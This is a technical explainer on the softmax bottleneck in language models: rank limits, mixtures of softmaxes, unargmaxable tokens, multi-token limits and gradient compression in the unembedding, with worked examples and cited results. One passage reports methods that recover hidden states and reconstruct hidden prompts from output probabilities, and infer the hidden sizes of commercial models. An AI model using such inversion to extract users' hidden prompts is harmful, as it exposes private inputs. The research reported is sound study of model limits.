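Dividing the first by the second cancels h, so the ratio of the two log-odds can't depend on the context. But it would have to be 2 in context 1 and ½ in context 2. With the vectors 1, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and car, h = 0.69 reproduces context 2 and h = 0 reproduces context 3, but no value of h reproduces context 1. Other vectors can reproduce context 1, but those vectors can't reproduce context 2.

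The log-probabilities in the table have rank 3, so the theorem rules out d = 1. Without context 3, the rank would be 2 and d = 1 would no longer satisfy the inequality d < rank(A) − 1, although the exact condition would still require two dimensions. With one dimension, the model could give cat and dog the same vector and predict 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 in contexts 1 and 2. These predictions match the average of the two contexts but lose the difference between them. With two dimensions, the token vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) and the hidden states (1.39, 0.69), (0.69, 1.39) and (0, 0) reproduce the whole table.

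### How tight the limit is in GPT-2

GPT-2 small can produce at most 769 linearly independent rows of log-probabilities. Among any 770 contexts, at least one has log-probabilities that are a weighted sum of the others', with the same weights for all 50,257 tokens. A distribution over that many tokens has 50,256 free entries, because the probabilities must add up to 1. GPT-2's normalized states lie on a 766-dimensional surface, so the distributions it can produce form a family of at most 766 dimensions. The rank limit is slightly higher than 766 because the surface is curved and the shift β moves it off the origin, which lets the states on it span all 768 dimensions.

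Making d as large as V would remove the limit, but GPT-2 small's token-vector table would then need 2.5 billion entries, twenty times the number of parameters in the whole model. Yang and colleagues also report that widening the recurrent models of the time beyond several hundred dimensions didn't improve them. Transformers have since become much wider. GPT-2 small has 65 vocabulary tokens per hidden dimension, and Llama 2 13B has about 6.

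The theorem doesn't give the size of the error. Tiny random changes can turn a table of rank 2 into one of full rank, so log-probabilities estimated from real text will almost never have exactly low rank. The practical question is how closely a table of rank d + 1 can approximate them. Yang and colleagues also assume that every token has some chance of occurring in every context. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that the logarithm of zero is undefined, and zero probabilities are likely in real data. A softmax can approach a distribution that contains zeros but can't reach it. Which tokens can be the most probable is a separate question, and the answer depends on how the token vectors are arranged as well as on their number of entries.

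### The mixture of softmaxes

Yang and colleagues wanted a higher rank without a wider table. Their mixture of softmaxes computes K hidden states for each context, turns each into a complete distribution using the same token vectors, and averages the results:

p_t = π₁ p_t⁽¹⁾ + π₂ p_t⁽²⁾ + … + π_K p_t⁽ᴷ⁾

The network also computes the weights π_k from the context, and they add up to 1. The logarithm of a sum isn't the sum of the logarithms, so the proof above no longer applies and the rank can exceed d + 1.

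Suppose cat, dog and car have the one-dimensional vectors 1, 2 and 0. A single softmax can make dog and car equally likely only at h = 0, where cat is just as likely. Averaging the distributions at h = ln 4 and h = −ln 4 gives dog and car 0.40 each and cat 0.19, a distribution that no single value of h can produce.

The mixture set records on the standard benchmarks of the time. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, it reached a perplexity of 54.44 with 22 million parameters, while the previous best recurrent model, AWD-LSTM, reached 57.3 with 24 million. When both models kept updating their weights during the test, the mixture reached 47.69 and AWD-LSTM 51.1. Perplexity also fell from 44.3 to 40.68 on WikiText-2 and from 42.77 to 37.10 on a corpus of a billion words.

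Several checks support the claim that rank contributed to the improvement. A control model averaged K hidden states before a single softmax, which leaves the rank limit in place because the average is still one hidden state. Its perplexity on Penn Treebank was 57.55, worse than the real mixture's 55.97 at the same stage of training. The real mixture's log-probabilities had rank 9,981 out of a possible 10,000, while those of the ordinary softmax and the control had ranks 400 and 280, exactly their numbers of dimensions. When the models predicted single characters, with a vocabulary far smaller than d, the mixture did not improve results on the test text.

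Yang and colleagues also varied the number of softmaxes:

| Softmaxes | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

The table supports the theory less strongly than the paper claims. Going from 10 softmaxes to 15 adds only 8 to the rank but still lowers perplexity by 0.36, and adding softmaxes also makes the model more flexible in ways unrelated to rank.

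Results from Kanai and colleagues give more reason to doubt that rank is decisive, since a higher rank did not always bring better predictions. They kept a single hidden state and replaced exp(z) in the softmax with exp(z) / (1 + exp(−z)), whose logarithm is not linear in z. This raised the rank on Penn Treebank from 402, the theoretical maximum for their softmax model with 400 dimensions and a constant for each token, to 4,640. It also improved perplexity without extra parameters. But a version that used only 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) reached a slightly better perplexity, 48.9 against 49.2, with a rank of 1,304. A third function reached rank 8,243 but had a perplexity in the hundreds of thousands, because its training was numerically unstable.

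Yang and colleagues picked out examples where the mixture did better than the control. In one, an article about international politics broke off after "the south". The mixture's top predictions included "africa", "african" and "korea", while the control's were "and", "of" and an end-of-sentence token. The control's predictions are the kind of compromise the toy model had to make. These selected examples illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

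The mixture slowed training, which usually took two to three times as long, and over six times as long in one single-GPU setting. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) tested the mixture along with many other changes to transformers. The mixture did not become standard, and Izzo (2026) notes in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that most modern transformers still use one ordinary softmax.

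### Does language need a high rank?

The theorem only matters if A has a high rank, which Yang and colleagues could not prove because nobody has the true distribution of a language. They pointed out that "korea" is likely to follow "north" in a news report on international politics but unlikely to in a textbook on US history. They also argued that if the rank were low, adding and subtracting a few hundred basic components could generate all meanings, and that linguists know of no such components. Neither argument is strong. The first shows that predictions depend on context, but not that they do so in more than a few hundred independent ways, and the components in the second needn't be anything a linguist would recognise.

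Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the dimensionality of text directly. For every four-token context in a corpus, they recorded the distribution of the fifth token and stacked these distributions in a table. Approximating the table at rank 1,000 to 2,000 halved the error, but the error became negligible only at rank 10,000 to 15,000, far more than the width of most models.

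Their table contains probabilities, however, while the softmax bottleneck concerns log probabilities, and the two can have very different ranks. If V token vectors are spaced evenly on a circle, so that d = 2, a long enough state pointing at one token gives that token nearly all the probability. With one such state per token, the table of probabilities has almost exactly 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. This table has rank V, although the logits that produce it have rank 2. With tens of thousands of tokens, the states would need to be extremely long, but the required length falls quickly as dimensions are added. Contexts with only one or two recorded continuations are common in five-token statistics, and their rows look much like the rows of this table.

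In a second, more informative experiment, Godey and colleagues froze several pretrained models, replaced each unembedding with one of restricted rank, and trained only the replacement, on about 150 million tokens. Perplexity became noticeably worse once the rank fell below roughly 1,000, regardless of model size. GPT-2 small's unembedding has a rank of at most 768, which is below that threshold. But the frozen layers had been trained with a full-rank unembedding and could not adapt to the replacement, so perplexity might worsen less in a model trained with a low-rank unembedding from the start.

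Izzo tested the premise on the logits themselves. For any string in the training text, an unconstrained model would minimise the training loss by giving each token a probability equal to the fraction of the string's occurrences in which that token came next. Izzo calls these probabilities the empirical next-token distribution and calculated them for 83,963 strings from the Pile, each between 1 and 64 tokens long. The strings occur anywhere from once to millions of times in the corpus. Izzo sampled them from set bands of length and frequency because almost every string in a purely random sample would have occurred only once.

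Izzo then fitted the best table of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each string received 2,560 free numbers in place of a hidden state, and each token received 2,560 in place of a token vector. An optimizer adjusted these numbers to minimise the loss. No network had to compute the states from the text, so the only constraint left was the rank limit. Izzo measured the fit by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

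The fitted table came far closer to the empirical distributions than any trained Pythia model, including the one with 12 billion parameters. So a 2,560-dimensional state is wide enough for this sample, and the trained models fall short for some other reason. Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis of Yang and colleagues does not hold for these strings.

The main caveat is that the sample is small. The fitted table covers fewer than 84,000 strings, while Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training. Izzo replies that those strings account for about 254 billion occurrences in the corpus. This makes the distributions of the frequent strings reliable, but the rank limit depends on the number of different contexts, which repeated occurrences don't increase. Each new string would add its own 2,560 numbers but would have to share the same token vectors with all the others. Izzo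 leaves open whether the fit would hold for a much larger sample.

The sample also contains many easy rows, since near-certain predictions need very few dimensions, as the circle example shows. Half of its strings have an empirical entropy of 0.24 nats or less, about that of a 94-to-6 split between two tokens. If a string occurs only once, its empirical distribution puts all the probability on a single token, which is unlikely to match the true distribution of the language. The test is strongest for frequent strings, and half of the strings in the sample occur at least 3,573 times each.

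Part of the gap between the fitted table and the trained models is desirable, because closing it would mean memorizing accidents of the corpus. Among the tenth of the strings where a model is furthest from the empirical distribution, the median string occurs only twice. But the models also do badly on some very frequent strings with many possible continuations. One fragment of Java code that ends in "private String" occurs 14,151 times, yet the 12-billion-parameter model's prediction is at a distance of 0.79 from the recorded continuations. Among strings with at least 10,000 occurrences, this model's error rises steeply with the empirical entropy (rank correlation 0.81). Random variation in training doesn't explain the overall gap, since the larger retrained models differ less from one another than from the empirical distributions.

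Trained models may even use fewer dimensions than the unembedding allows. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of models' predictions. The rows are up to 10,000 opening passages, and each column combines a possible continuation with a token that might follow it. Each continuation passes through all the layers, so the unembedding doesn't limit the rank of such a table to d. They nevertheless found that low-rank tables approximate it well across many models, and that the approximation is about as good for larger tables. This structure is absent at the start of training but appears early on, which suggests that models learn it from text. However, the tables describe models' predictions, so the structure could come partly from the models' design.

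The evidence that rank limits the predictions of models a few thousand dimensions wide is therefore weak. At GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the restricted-rank experiment suggests that rank does limit predictions, though Izzo fitted nothing that narrow. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as partly impeding expressivity in practice, which is about as much as these experiments support. The experiments concern only what a model can represent, but the unembedding may also affect how well the layers learn.

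### Recovering the hidden state

Because a model can output only a small family of distributions, each one contains a lot of information about the hidden state that produced it. The log-odds between any token t and a fixed reference token r equal (w_t − w_r) · ĥ, so the log-odds of d tokens give d linear equations in the d unknown entries of ĥ. With the log-odds in a list a, and the differences w_t − w_r as the rows of a d-by-d matrix D, the equations become a = Dĥ. If D is invertible, ĥ = D⁻¹a. Someone who has the weights can therefore calculate the normalized state exactly, while someone with only the probabilities can determine it up to an unknown linear map, which preserves any weighted-sum relation between states but not their lengths or angles. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves this as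 its first theorem. In GPT-2 small, 769 log-probabilities would be enough to determine the state, and the other 49,488 could then be calculated from it.

The condition on D matters, and the vocabulary from the first section fails it. With car as the reference, cat's difference is (1, −3) and dog's is (0.8, −2.4), which is just 0.8 times the first. The two equations repeat each other, so the outputs can't distinguish the state (1, 0.5) from (4, 1.5). If dog's vector were (1, 1) instead, its difference would be (1, −2). The log-odds for the state (1, 0.5) would be −0.5 and 0, and the equations

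ĥ₁ − 3ĥ₂ = −0.5  and  ĥ₁ − 2ĥ₂ = 0

have the single solution (1, 0.5).

Real vocabularies come close to the same failure when two tokens have nearly identical vectors, as many under-trained tokens do. Nazir and colleagues got better results from a random set of d + 100 tokens than from the first d in the vocabulary, probably because some of those first tokens had almost linearly dependent vectors. They used the recovered states to train a second model that reconstructs hidden prompts. It recovered more prompts exactly than an earlier method that used the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, so the smaller set of tokens evidently kept all the information the earlier method could use. Given the output for a single token, the new model recovered 24.3% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat, against 17.0% for the earlier method, and 27.0% against 26.6% for the base Llama 2 model.

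What this recovers is the vector that enters the unembedding, without the mean and length that GPT-2's final normalization has already removed.

The outputs also reveal d, since the log-probabilities from enough different contexts span about d dimensions. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues and, separately, Finlayson and colleagues used this to infer the hidden sizes of commercial models whose weights are secret.

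## Tokens and groups of tokens that no hidden state can favour

The arrangement of the token vectors can rule out particular predictions, which the rank limit does not do. This is easiest to see if we treat the vectors as points in space.

### A point inside a triangle

Take three tokens, A, B and C, with the vectors (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). They form a triangle, and a fourth token, M, lies inside it at (0.2, 0.1). Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners. For M the weights are 0.4, 0.325 and 0.275:

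(0.2, 0.1) = 0.4 × (2, 0) + 0.325 × (−1, 2) + 0.275 × (−1, −2)

As with dog in the three-token vocabulary of the first section, the logits have the same relation for every hidden state:

z_M = 0.4 z_A + 0.325 z_B + 0.275 z_C

M therefore never ranks strictly first. Even the state (2, 1), which points in the same direction as M's vector, gives A a logit of 4 and M only 0.5. M can tie for first only if A, B and C all have the same logit, which here happens only when the state is zero. M's probability never rises above about 0.252, and it falls towards zero as the state grows longer in any direction.

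The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A token whose vector lies in the convex hull of the others can never rank strictly first, because some other token is always at least as probable. Its probability therefore can't exceed one half. If the vector lies outside that hull, a flat boundary separates it from the other vectors. A hidden state perpendicular to this boundary and pointing towards the token's side ranks the token first, and lengthening the state pushes the token's probability towards 1. Subtracting the same vector from every token vector moves all the points together, so it can change a vector's length but not whether it lies in the hull of the others.

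A mixture of softmaxes can't make M more probable than all three of A, B and C either. The exponential function curves upwards, so 0.4 p_A + 0.325 p_B + 0.275 p_C is at least p_M in each softmax. The softmaxes share their token vectors, so the inequality also holds for their average.

An output bias, a learned constant added to each token's logit, can change the result. If M has a bias of 1 and the others have none, M ranks first at the zero state with a probability of 0.48. It stays first only in a small triangle around the origin, and at (0.6, 0) A ranks above it. With a bias, the length of the state therefore affects the order of the tokens. GPT-2 has no output bias. Its β adds a fixed amount to each token's logit by shifting the state, so the convex hull argument already covers it.

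### Stolen probability

In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the convex hull result for language models. The title is their name for the effect, in which words on the hull take probability from words inside it. They were concerned about infrequent words that complete common phrases, such as "America" after "the United States of". If such a word's vector lay inside the hull, the model could never predict it confidently.

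They trained AWD-LSTM and mixture-of-softmaxes models on WikiText-2 with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. Exact hull algorithms were too slow above ten dimensions, so they wrote an approximate detector. For each word, it eliminates directions in which some other word scores higher, and labels the word interior if no directions remain. They also recorded the highest probability the model gave each word anywhere in the training text. The table shows the average of these maxima for the top 500 interior words, and for the top 500 words in a random set as large as the interior set. The trigram column gives the same average for a model based on counts of three-word sequences, which has no token vectors.

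| Model | Dimensions | Words labelled interior | Interior | Random | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 31.3% | 15.6% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 43.3% | 12.5% |
| Mixture | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 22.9% | 16.8% |
| Mixture | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 50.5% | 22.6% |
| Mixture | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 51.4% | 30.9% |

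The counts don't reliably show how many words were interior. Demeter and colleagues set the detector's sensitivity to the lowest level that labelled at least 1,000 words interior, so it would have reported at least that many in any model. Nearly all its positive results were correct in tests with up to ten dimensions, but nobody could check it in the larger spaces. The last row also looks doubtful, because an interior word without a sizeable bias can't have a probability above 50%. An average of 40.0% over 500 words therefore suggests that some of them were on the hull.

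The models had output biases. A large enough bias can lift the bound on an interior word's probability, as the example of M shows, although Demeter and colleagues argued that biases only rescale that probability and can't lift the bound. In the 100-dimensional mixture, however, the biases of interior words averaged only −0.13.

To estimate how much this effect worsened predictions, they blended the 100-dimensional mixture with the trigram model in contexts that had preceded an interior word in training. Test perplexity on interior words fell from 645.6 to 306.7, but total perplexity fell only from 67.4 to 67.0. Interior words were also less disadvantaged in models with more dimensions, so it remained unclear whether the effect mattered in larger models.

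### An exact test on 150 models

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximate detector with an exact test. They call a token unargmaxable if no state gives it the highest probability. To rank token t first, a state x must satisfy one inequality for every other token i:

(w_i − w_t) · x + (b_i − b_t) < 0

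Here b_i and b_t are the output biases, if the model has any. Linear programming either finds a state that satisfies all the inequalities or proves that none exists. For M without biases, multiplying the three inequalities by 0.4, 0.325 and 0.275 and adding them gives the contradiction 0 < 0, so no state satisfies all three. The search allows entries of x between −100 and 100.

Running this test on a whole vocabulary would take too long, so a faster search comes first. It starts with the token's own vector as the hidden state, much as the Calvin demo does when it skips GPT-2's layers. If another token scores highest, the search reflects the state across the boundary where the two tokens tie, repeating this up to 2,500 times. The linear programme then tests only the tokens for which this search fails.

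Grivas and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, and found no unargmaxable tokens. The fast search was conclusive for every token, taking fewer than 1.2 steps on average. The few GPT-2 tokens that lose on their own input therefore have the highest score for some other hidden state.

Thirteen of 143 translation models had unargmaxable tokens. All 13 came from a group of 32 Helsinki models with 512 dimensions and an output bias. Most of the affected tokens were single characters, and almost all the others were garbled strings of Unicode. Only two were word stems, "erecti" in a Bulgarian–English model and "Предварительны", most of a Russian word for "preliminary", in an English–Russian one. Both were rare by-products of how the tokenizer splits words, and the models could spell the same text with other tokens. An unargmaxable token can still appear when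 a program samples from the distribution, because its probability isn't zero.

Interior points are rare in high dimensions. Grivas and colleagues expect none among 10,000 random token vectors once there are more than about 30 dimensions. Training can still make a winning state hard to find for some tokens, and the number of such tokens can vary with the model's random starting weights. In three Chinese–English models that differed only in those weights, the fast search failed on 8, 3 and 366 tokens, although the exact test then found a winning state for all of them.

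*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) considered stolen probability as a possible reason that language models improve when they can look up similar contexts in a stored collection. It ran the Grivas code on two transformers, one trained for the study and one published earlier, and found no unargmaxable words in either. Neither set of tests included GPT-J, whose many under-trained tokens would be natural candidates. Wider models should have fewer interior tokens, though, since they have fewer tokens per dimension. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes a way to search for unargmaxable tokens in a commercial model using only its outputs.

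### Opposite corners of a square

Even if every token can rank first, some pairs may be unable to take the top two places. Put four tokens at the corners of a square: king at (1, 1), queen at (1, −1), man at (−1, 1) and woman at (−1, −1). Each is a corner of the hull, so each can win. The state (1, 0) puts king and queen on top together, and similar states work for the other three sides of the square. The diagonals are different, because king + woman and queen + man both equal (0, 0). For every state,

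z_king + z_woman = z_queen + z_man

Exponentiating the equation gives p_king × p_woman = p_queen × p_man, so king and woman cannot both be more likely than either queen or man. If king and woman are equally likely, neither can have a probability above one quarter.

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, use these words in a sentence about a jester who must choose whether to bow first to a woman or a king. The right distribution peaks at "king" and "woman", but a hidden state between their vectors is also close to the vectors for "queen" and "man". The four vectors form roughly a parallelogram, so, as with a square, the two pairs of opposite corners have roughly equal sums. A wider hidden state doesn't help if the vectors keep this arrangement.

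Chang and McCallum prove a more general result. If a set of token vectors is linearly dependent and lies on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, as all of GPT-2's token vectors do, then the set contains a group of tokens whose logits can't all be positive and higher than those of the other tokens in the set.

Real parallelograms are inexact, so the limit is softer in practice. If ε is the difference w_king + w_woman − w_queen − w_man, then

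(p_king × p_woman) / (p_queen × p_man) = exp(ε · ĥ)

Giving king and woman probabilities of 0.45 each and queen and man 0.05 each requires a ratio of 81, so ε · ĥ must be about 4.4. Without the learned scale and shift, GPT-2's normalized states have a length of about 27.7. A mismatch of length 0.16, or 4% of an average token vector, would be enough if the state pointed along it. The state must also keep king and woman ahead of the rest of the vocabulary, so its direction can't be chosen for these four words alone. Even so, these probabilities are strictly impossible only if the four token vectors form an almost perfect parallelogram. Chang and McCallum accept that the right ranking is usually possible in theory, but argue that models may fail to learn the state that produces it.

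They tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two words from a four-word analogy and end where one of the two should follow. The token vectors stayed frozen, and the test used word pairs that were absent from training. Some pairs were diagonals of the parallelogram, like king and woman, and others were edges, like king and queen. The table gives test perplexities for a single softmax and a mixture of three:

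| Type of analogy | Diagonal, single | Diagonal, mixture | Edge, single | Edge, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 3.30 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| World capitals | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.70 |
| Cities and states | 2.25 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| Family | 2.95 | 2.82 | 2.38 | 2.27 |

A mixture of softmaxes can represent a diagonal pair by using one softmax for each word. For places, the mixture improved diagonals much more than edges. For family words, the category that includes king and woman, it improved both by almost the same small amount. The geometry therefore seems to matter for some analogies, but the paper's main example is not among the clearest cases.

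One test sentence describes a traveller who has visited Paris and Germany and prefers one of them. The single softmax gave Paris a probability of 0.893, France 0.045 and Germany 0.033. Chang and McCallum's extension of the mixture, which also reads hidden states from earlier layers and positions, gave Paris 0.544 and Germany 0.389.

The differences were small on ordinary web text. The mixture reduced GPT-2 small's perplexity from 18.72 to 18.63, and the extended version reduced it to 18.29. The extended version's improvement was three to five times as large in the most ambiguous 5–10% of contexts. This fits the several-peaks explanation, though the extra inputs may also have helped.

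### Every group of k tokens

The triangle and the square illustrate the two ways four points can lie in a plane. Either one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, or the points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. Radon's theorem extends this to d dimensions, where any d + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. For any hidden state, the logit at the shared point is a weighted average of the first group's logits and also of the second group's, so no state can give every token in one group a higher logit than every token in the other.

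Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, use this to find how many dimensions, d, a model needs to spread probability evenly over any k tokens. They ask whether some table of token vectors has, for every group of k tokens, a hidden state that gives each token in the group a probability approaching 1/k as the state is multiplied by ever larger factors. If the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens and more than d tokens, such a table exists if and only if d ≥ 2k.

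If d is smaller than 2k, the smaller of Radon's two groups has at most k tokens, and no state can rank it above the other group. If it has fewer than k tokens, it is the overlap of two groups of k, and adding the states that favour those two groups would give a state that favours the overlap. A table that had a state favouring each group of k would therefore also have one for each smaller group, which Radon's theorem rules out.

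If d is at least 2k, there is an explicit construction. Give each token t its own number a_t and the vector (a_t, a_t², …, a_t^d). The logit of t is then a polynomial in a_t, with the entries of the state as coefficients. To favour a chosen group, use the polynomial

−(a − a₁)² (a − a₂)² … (a − a_k)²

where a₁, …, a_k are the numbers of the chosen tokens. It equals zero for these tokens and is negative for all others. Its degree is 2k, which is why 2k dimensions are enough. The dot product can't produce the polynomial's constant term, but that term is the same for every token, so softmax ignores it.

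GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. Token vectors of that width can be arranged so that every group of up to 384 tokens has a hidden state that favours it, but no arrangement can do this for every group of 385. GPT-2's trained vectors may not do it even for every pair. Four dimensions are enough for all pairs under the best arrangement, so when no hidden state can put king and woman in the top two places, the cause is how training arranged the vectors rather than a lack of dimensions.

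For single tokens (k = 1), two dimensions are enough for every token to have the highest logit at some hidden state, however large the vocabulary is. The construction puts the token vectors at different points (a, a²) on a parabola. The hidden state (2a₁, −1) then gives each token the logit a₁² − (a − a₁)², which is highest for the token with a = a₁. A circle also works, since every token vector on it is a corner of the convex hull. One dimension is too few for more than two tokens, because only the tokens at the two ends of the line can have the highest logit.

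According to *Lost in Backpropagation*, two dimensions are also enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision. With the token vectors on the circle, lengthening a state that points at one token raises that token's probability continuously from 1/V, at length zero, towards 1. The most likely token always has a probability of at least 1/V, so some length gives the correct value. The other tokens' probabilities may still be wrong.

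### What a normalized state can reach

These constructions allow hidden states of any length, while the final normalization fixes the length. Without an output bias, this doesn't affect which tokens can rank first, because changing a state's length doesn't change the tokens' order. RMSNorm leaves every direction available, even after a learned scale with no zero entries, so any token that can rank first without normalization can also rank first with it.

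GPT-2's LayerNorm restricts states further, to an ellipsoid within a hyperplane. If every direction in which a token scores highest misses that ellipsoid, GPT-2 can never rank the token first, even if its vector is a corner of the hull. The test by Grivas and colleagues wouldn't detect this, because it accepts any state within its numerical limits. They also suspect that some regions are so hard to find that training never teaches the layers to reach them. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) divides a ball of possible final states into regions according to the next n tokens the model would most likely produce. These regions shrink exponentially with n, until a transformer can no longer reach them.

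Length matters much more for probabilities. If 50,257 token vectors are spaced evenly on a circle, the length of the state times the length of the token vectors must be about 100 million for one token to reach a probability of one half. In GPT-2, this product is only about 110 for a token vector of average length, but in 768 dimensions that is enough.

The polynomial construction has the same weakness, with gaps that shrink very quickly as the group grows. Zucchet and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for states of length 1, token vectors no longer than 1 and a finite factor multiplying the logits. The theorem also allows small errors in the state, since real layers can't hit a target exactly. Random token vectors then work with high probability if d is at least some constant times k log(V/k). The predicted distribution is close to even, but not exactly even. The number of dimensions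 required still grows roughly in proportion to k, but it is larger than 2k.

To test whether the width of the hidden state matters in trained models, Zucchet and colleagues generated artificial text in which each word depends only on the previous two, using probabilities taken from a collection of children's stories. Their standard transformer had four layers and 4 million parameters. They measured a context's ambiguity as the exponential of the entropy of its true next-word distribution, which equals k when k words are equally likely. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model did worse on the more ambiguous ones, where it gave too much probability to words that never followed. Widening the hidden state improved predictions mainly in ambiguous contexts and hardly changed them where the next word was certain. Longer training improved predictions about equally in both kinds of context.

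For natural text, they compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMo-2 13B, using the larger model's predictions in place of the unknown true distribution. They estimated how common each context was by counting similar hidden states in a sample of 100,000 sequences. Among contexts that were about equally common, the smaller model again differed more from the larger one in the ambiguous ones. The two models agreed closely in some rare contexts where they could copy from earlier text.

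The OLMo comparison can't isolate the effect of width, because the two models also differ in their number of parameters. Zucchet and colleagues identify other reasons why ambiguous contexts are harder, including slower learning and noise from seeing only one sampled continuation at a time. The artificial text gives better evidence that width matters, but it doesn't test the exact threshold of 2k.

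## What the unembedding does to the training signal

Token vectors also affect which hidden states the layers learn to produce, because the training signal reaches the layers only through those vectors.

### The gradient on the hidden state

As in the gradient on token vectors, the derivative of the loss with respect to token t's logit is p_t − y_t, and o is the token that came next. A small change in the normalized state ĥ changes that logit in proportion to w_t, so adding up the effects over the vocabulary gives

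∂L/∂ĥ = Σ_t (p_t − y_t) w_t = Σ_t p_t w_t − w_o

The last sum is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. Gradient descent moves the hidden state towards the observed token's vector and away from this average.

In the three-token vocabulary, the state (1, 0.5) gives cat a probability of 0.27, dog 0.29 and car 0.44, so the average token vector is (0.50, 1.49). If the text continues with "cat", the descent direction is

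(1, 0) − (0.50, 1.49) = (0.50, −1.49)

This step points mainly away from car, which has the highest probability and the longest vector. Taking a tenth of it moves the state to (1.05, 0.35), where each token has a probability of about one third. Cat's probability has risen, but moving away from car has also raised dog's, because dog's vector lies between the other two.

In GPT-2, the gradient then passes back through the final normalization, which removes any component that would only change the mean or the length of h. The final hidden state gets its signal only from the prediction at its own position, while states at earlier layers also get signals from later positions through attention.

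Suppose the same context occurs many times, and token t follows it in a fraction f_t of cases. The average gradient on the context's hidden state is Σ p_t w_t − Σ f_t w_t, which is zero when the average token vector weighted by the model's probabilities p_t equals the one weighted by f_t. This condition imposes d equations, whereas matching every probability would impose V − 1. In the toy vocabulary, dog's vector is 0.8 times cat's plus 0.2 times car's, so a context that "dog" always follows gives the state the same average gradient as one that "cat" follows 80% of the time and "car" 20%. Only the gradients on the token vectors differ between the two cases.

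### A rank limit on each training step

In *Lost in Backpropagation* (March 2026), Nathan Godey and Yoav Artzi of Cornell University argue that this compression makes language models train less efficiently than they could, however their layers are designed. Their proof compares two tables, each with one row per context and one column per token. The first holds the gradient on the logits. If training could adjust the logits directly, the steepest step would change them in proportion to this table. The second holds the change in the logits that a real training step produces. The table of logits has rank at most d before and after the step, so the change has rank at most 2d, or 1,536 in GPT-2 small.

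The gradient table usually has a much higher rank. Suppose each of k tokens has a context that only that token ever follows in the training text, as "earth" might follow "down-to-". In that context's row, the token's entry is negative, all other entries are positive, and the row adds up to zero. If k is smaller than V, keeping only the columns for these k tokens drops only positive entries, so the negative entry in each row outweighs the others combined. A square table with this property always has full rank, so the gradient table has rank at least k. If k equals V, the rank is V − 1. Godey and Artzi prove a similar result for small batches of text late in training, and in Pythia models they found that the gradient's rank approached V as the batch grew.

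So no training step can change the logits exactly in proportion to their gradient. But the 2d bound follows from the rank limit alone. It would hold even if someone could directly set every hidden state and token vector to its best value, so it isn't evidence that the layers receive a poor signal.

A gradient can have a high rank even when most of it lies in relatively few dimensions. In Pythia 1B, fewer than 1,000 components reproduced 70% of the gradient, although reproducing 99.9% took up to 30,000 in a batch of 500,000 tokens. The model's hidden state has 2,048 dimensions, so an unembedding could in principle pass back a large part of the gradient.

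### How much of the gradient survives

The logit gradient at one position is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The first is a change in the logits that some movement of the hidden state could produce. The second is perpendicular to all such changes, and it becomes zero when backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposed unembedding matrix. Godey and Artzi measured both parts on 10,000 web documents in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The second part was 95–99% as long as the whole gradient.

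If the removed part has 95–99% of the gradient's length, the surviving part has between √(1 − 0.99²) = 0.14 and √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 of that length, rather than 1–5%, because the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up. These values match the cosines of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the whole gradient and its surviving part.

Random projection gives a rough baseline (this calculation is not from their paper). Projecting a vector from a V-dimensional space onto a random d-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, d/V of its squared length, and so about √(d/V) of its length. This is about 0.12 for GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, and 0.25 for Llama 3.1 70B, with 8,192 dimensions and 128,256 tokens. The trained matrices thus keep about as much as random ones would. Godey and Artzi make the same comparison in *Gradient Bottleneck*, the page that accompanies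 their released models, and add that the trained matrix doesn't learn to preserve the gradient's dominant directions.

Much of this follows from the shape of the matrix. When only one token's logit has an error, the share of the error's squared length that survives depends on the token. If the matrix has rank d, these shares add up to d over the whole vocabulary, so their average is exactly d/V and training can only redistribute them. A matrix that preserves the most gradient can still be very bad for prediction. For example, an unembedding could pass back the errors of GPT-2's 768 most common tokens in full by giving each of them its own dimension, but the other 49,489 tokens would then all have the zero vector, and the model couldn't tell them apart.

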